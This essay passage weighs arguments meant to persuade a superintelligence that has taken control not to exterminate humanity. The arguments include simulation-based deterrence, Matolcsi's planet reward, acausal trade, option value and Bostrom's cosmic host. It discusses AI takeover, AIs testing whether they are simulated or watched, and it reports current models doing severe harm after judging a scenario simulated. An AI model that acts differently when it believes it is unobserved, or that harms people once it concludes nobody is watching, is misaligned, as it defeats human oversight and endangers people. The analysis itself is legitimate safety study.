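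Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version of the message, found a more basic problem. An AI that values only what happens in the real world has nothing to lose if it is in a simulation, so it should act as if its world is real, however unlikely it thinks that is.

Turchin replies that aliens or a hidden rival AI might be watching in the real world too. He also points out that a developer may test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, so an AI that fails the test would never make any real paperclips. The second reply answers Hobson, but it works only if developers can fool a superintelligence with a simulated world before they have released one.

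Hobson's objection gets some support from tests of today's models, in which Anthropic's newer Claude models did severe harm only after stating that they were in a simulation. Nobody had given the models a reason to think that it mattered how they treated a simulated victim.

### A reward outside the simulation

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed that humanity publicly promise that, if it ever built a safe superintelligence, it would simulate AIs that had escaped human control and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. An AI that had escaped in the real world would have to wonder whether it was one of the simulated ones, though by Hobson's reasoning it might not care whether it was.

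Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces the threat with a payment:

1. A civilisation that has built a superintelligence sharing its values simulates many worlds in which an AI takes over.
2. An AI passes if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people free, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them.
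3. An AI that passes receives 10 planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

The AI must rewrite its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it tries to find out.

Suppose an AI wants real paperclips and assigns probability p to being in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is simulated, so sparing is better when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%. A reward of 1,000 planets would lower the threshold to about 0.1%. The planets it gains are outside the simulation, so Hobson's objection no longer applies.

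The AI might lose more from the delay than from giving up a planet. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates that the AI could lose up to one part in 100 million of everything within its reach by waiting a year. If it had a 10% chance of being in a simulation, it would need more than nine parts in 100 million in return. He thinks people who want to save their families would readily set aside about that much.

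Humans in worlds where they kept control of AI would provide the reward, to save people in worlds where humans lost control. This is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. An AI in our world would spare people because it predicted that humans who kept control elsewhere would reward AIs that did so.

Soares has argued that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, will not save humanity. Matolcsi quotes his objections to this kind of trade, including that successful worlds may be too rare to offer enough in return. A forecaster who gives humanity a 20% chance may just not know an outcome that is already almost settled. If success required 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, only one world in 2⁷⁵ would succeed. Soares says the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for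 everyone else, even if they offered all their matter.

The survivors might still have enough to trade for a planet. To make the trade worthwhile, they would have to offer more than 2⁷⁵ planets for each one spared. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, and if each galaxy holds 100 billion stars like the Sun, their combined mass is about 3,600 times that of 2⁷⁵ Earths. Saving one Earth would therefore take about 0.03% of what the survivors had. But they would not have nearly enough to trade for even a month's delay. Matolcsi doubts that success is so rare. He would also count civilisations that resembled ours 200 years ago and have since been luckier or more careful.

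Successful humans also might not give up the promised planets. Soares suspects they would find better uses for them, and Wei Dai notes in the comments that nobody today can bind people in the far future. Matolcsi compares his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures, which would be one cent for someone with $1 million. Dai replies that people who could use unlimited resources would miss a planet more than a rich adult would miss a cent.

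One commenter suggests that an AI that had conquered the universe could simulate far more young AIs than humans could, and let them all do as they liked. A young AI would then expect to be in one of those simulations rather than one run by humans. Matolcsi answers that the size of the rewards matters more than the number of simulations. To offer more than humans, the AI would have to give away real planets, and it has no reason to give away several to avoid losing one.

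Even if the trade worked, it would do little to protect people who stood in the AI's way. Matolcsi proposes giving the AI less for every death during the takeover, but an AI would accept less if killing people made it more likely to gain control of the whole universe.

### Judges who want the opposite

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Critics replied that a different god might punish believers. An AI that worries about hidden judges has the same difficulty. If f is the chance that a judge would take everything from it for sparing people, it should spare them only when

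e − f > c

If e is 0.5% and f is 0.6%, the agent should kill them. The argument looked strong because the agent would give up so little by sparing them, but that also means almost any difference between e and f will determine what it should do, and nobody can measure either.

Most of the possible judges sound far-fetched, including one hostile to humans. Simulators might reward skill at pursuing a goal, and so penalize an AI that wasted resources on its makers. Many might not care what happened to the people. Turchin himself expects superintelligences to simulate the origins of other AIs to learn what they may meet in space, and such simulators would have no reason to reward mercy. Matolcsi replies that descendants of humanity would have an especially good reason to simulate this moment on Earth, and he doubts that many other simulators are equally likely. That makes it plausible that e is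 larger than f, though his argument is weaker if misaligned AIs usually win.

An AI that acted on every small chance of a huge loss would also be easy to exploit. In another argument, Turchin claims that he is the only conscious being in the universe and that the universe will cease to exist if he dies. His argument requires the AI to give this kind of claim only about a one in 1,000 chance. But somebody else could claim that the universe will end unless the AI kills everyone. Turchin accepts that an AI might protect itself by ignoring all such claims, but he argues that the chance of being in a simulation is too large to ignore.

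A superintelligence would also know why people were giving it these arguments. A commenter on the 2017 version objected that Turchin would argue against extermination whether or not his arguments were true, so they are weak evidence. Turchin replied that offers are different, because if he promises paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to keep the promise. The commenter pointed out that he could be lying. Turchin's wish to live gives him a reason to make the promise, but he would have less reason to keep it once he was safe.

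His motives affect how far the AI should trust his percentages, but not the inequality, which it can check for itself. A superintelligence could probably think of all 40 arguments without help, so it would learn little from the message except that some humans had promised to run the tests.

### Keeping the choice open

Killing people is irreversible, while sparing them lets the AI decide later, a benefit called option value. Turchin therefore advises the AI to put off every irreversible act until it has stopped improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that living humans will eventually prove to be worth a thousandth of everything the AI owns, the expected gain from keeping them is one part in 100 million, ten times Greenblatt's billionth.

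Turchin suggests that the AI might want to study human consciousness, which it may lack, or learn from humans how civilisations come to build AIs. He adds that deciding whether his arguments are right could take more computing power than the AI would gain from people's atoms, so it might do better to spare people first and consider the arguments later, when it is the size of a galaxy.

Most of these reasons don't require sparing all eight billion people. A few thousand in a space station would be enough for research and could repopulate a planet later. For some purposes, records would be enough. Turchin proposes that an AI that needed Earth's materials could copy human minds into software first and rebuild Earth when resources were easier to obtain. This would preserve most of the option value without keeping anyone physically alive.

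A judge could make sparing everyone more attractive by offering a larger reward for it. Matolcsi would give the full 10 planets only if humanity stayed alive and free on Earth, and 2 planets if the AI kept a smaller free population or ran everyone as software. An AI that could store human minds using almost no resources would then leave Earth alone only if it thought the chance that it was in a simulation was above 11%. If storing minds earned no reward, the threshold would be 9%.

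The option value of sparing people also shrinks as the AI learns. Once it had studied them thoroughly and found no further use for them, it would have little reason to keep the choice open.

### A rule for the strong and the weak

Turchin also argues that an AI owes humans something for creating it, and that it would gain by being the kind of agent that honors such debts. He uses the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift when they reach town. Once there, the man would gain by not paying. But a driver who can read people would leave behind a man who wouldn't pay, so a man who would pay does better.

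The puzzle works only because the driver's choice depends on what this particular man will do. Humans can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to choose that way, and competing companies may release the AI regardless. If humans would have built the AI whether or not it was going to repay them, it gains nothing by repaying. This supports Soares's view that an AI's skill at such puzzles won't help humans. Turchin replies that people who expected betrayal would refuse to build AI, so some AIs would never exist. But some people who see a serious risk of extinction, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, still work for companies that build AI.

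A superintelligence might have a better reason to spare others if it expected to be the weaker side one day. It could meet an older civilisation, or build a successor more capable than itself. Turchin points out that an AI that built a successor would have the same problem with it that humans have with AI. It would benefit from a rule that the strong spare the weak, especially their makers.

Wanting others to follow a rule is no reason to follow it, unless one agent's choice is linked to another's. Two copies of the same program, given the same question in separate rooms, will give the same answer. If each knows this, it can treat its own choice as settling both. Let m be the chance that an agent will one day be at the mercy of a stronger one, and let d be how much its own mercy raises the chance that the stronger one spares it. Mercy pays when

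m × d > c

If m and d are both 1%, their product is one in 10,000, a hundred times Turchin's millionth. The link could be strong between an AI and a close copy of itself, but d might be zero between an AI and an alien mind with a different history. In that case, the argument would not justify giving up anything to spare others.

Such a rule could also fail because the strongest agent has nobody to fear, and so has no selfish reason to spare the second strongest. If the second strongest knows this, it gains nothing by sparing the third, and so on down to humans. The rule can survive only if no agent is ever sure that it is the strongest, or if the strongest can see which agents spared weaker ones and chooses to reward them.

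### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation, or gods. One reason to expect a host is that if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

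The host might influence places it can't reach. Suppose an AI on Earth wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are. A distant civilisation could make some in its own region if it predicted that an AI in this situation would respect its wishes. If the AI could work out what those wishes were, it would have a reason to respect them, even though neither side would ever receive a message from the other. Members of the host could coordinate in the same way, which might produce shared norms.

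Bostrom also thinks there are moral reasons to follow such norms. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it should leave it open. These reasons would not influence an AI without moral concern, which would follow the norms only if it expected to benefit.

He is writing for the humans who will build a superintelligence, and he doesn't claim that cosmic norms would protect them from it. The norms might give every civilisation an equal say or give more weight to those with more energy or power, in which case humans would hardly count. He expects the host to prefer newcomers that cooperate and can be satisfied with limited resources, which would favour an AI that left room for others. But he adds that if AIs that escape their makers' control usually end up with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, the host might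 prefer that humans lose control of theirs as well.

A later critique, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, argues that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. It also raises the question of whether the idea could ever be tested. If it can't be, an AI deciding whether to spare people can't tell which choice the host would reward, which is the same problem it would have with an unknown judge.

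Bostrom acknowledges that some of the selfish reasons for following cosmic norms depend on uncertainty and may disappear as an agent learns more. An AI that spared people only because it didn't know who was watching would have strong reason to find out, and might kill them once it was satisfied that nobody was. Matolcsi's rules are meant to prevent this by requiring the AI to bind itself before it investigates. An AI that broke the rules by investigating first would lose the reward only if it was in a simulation.
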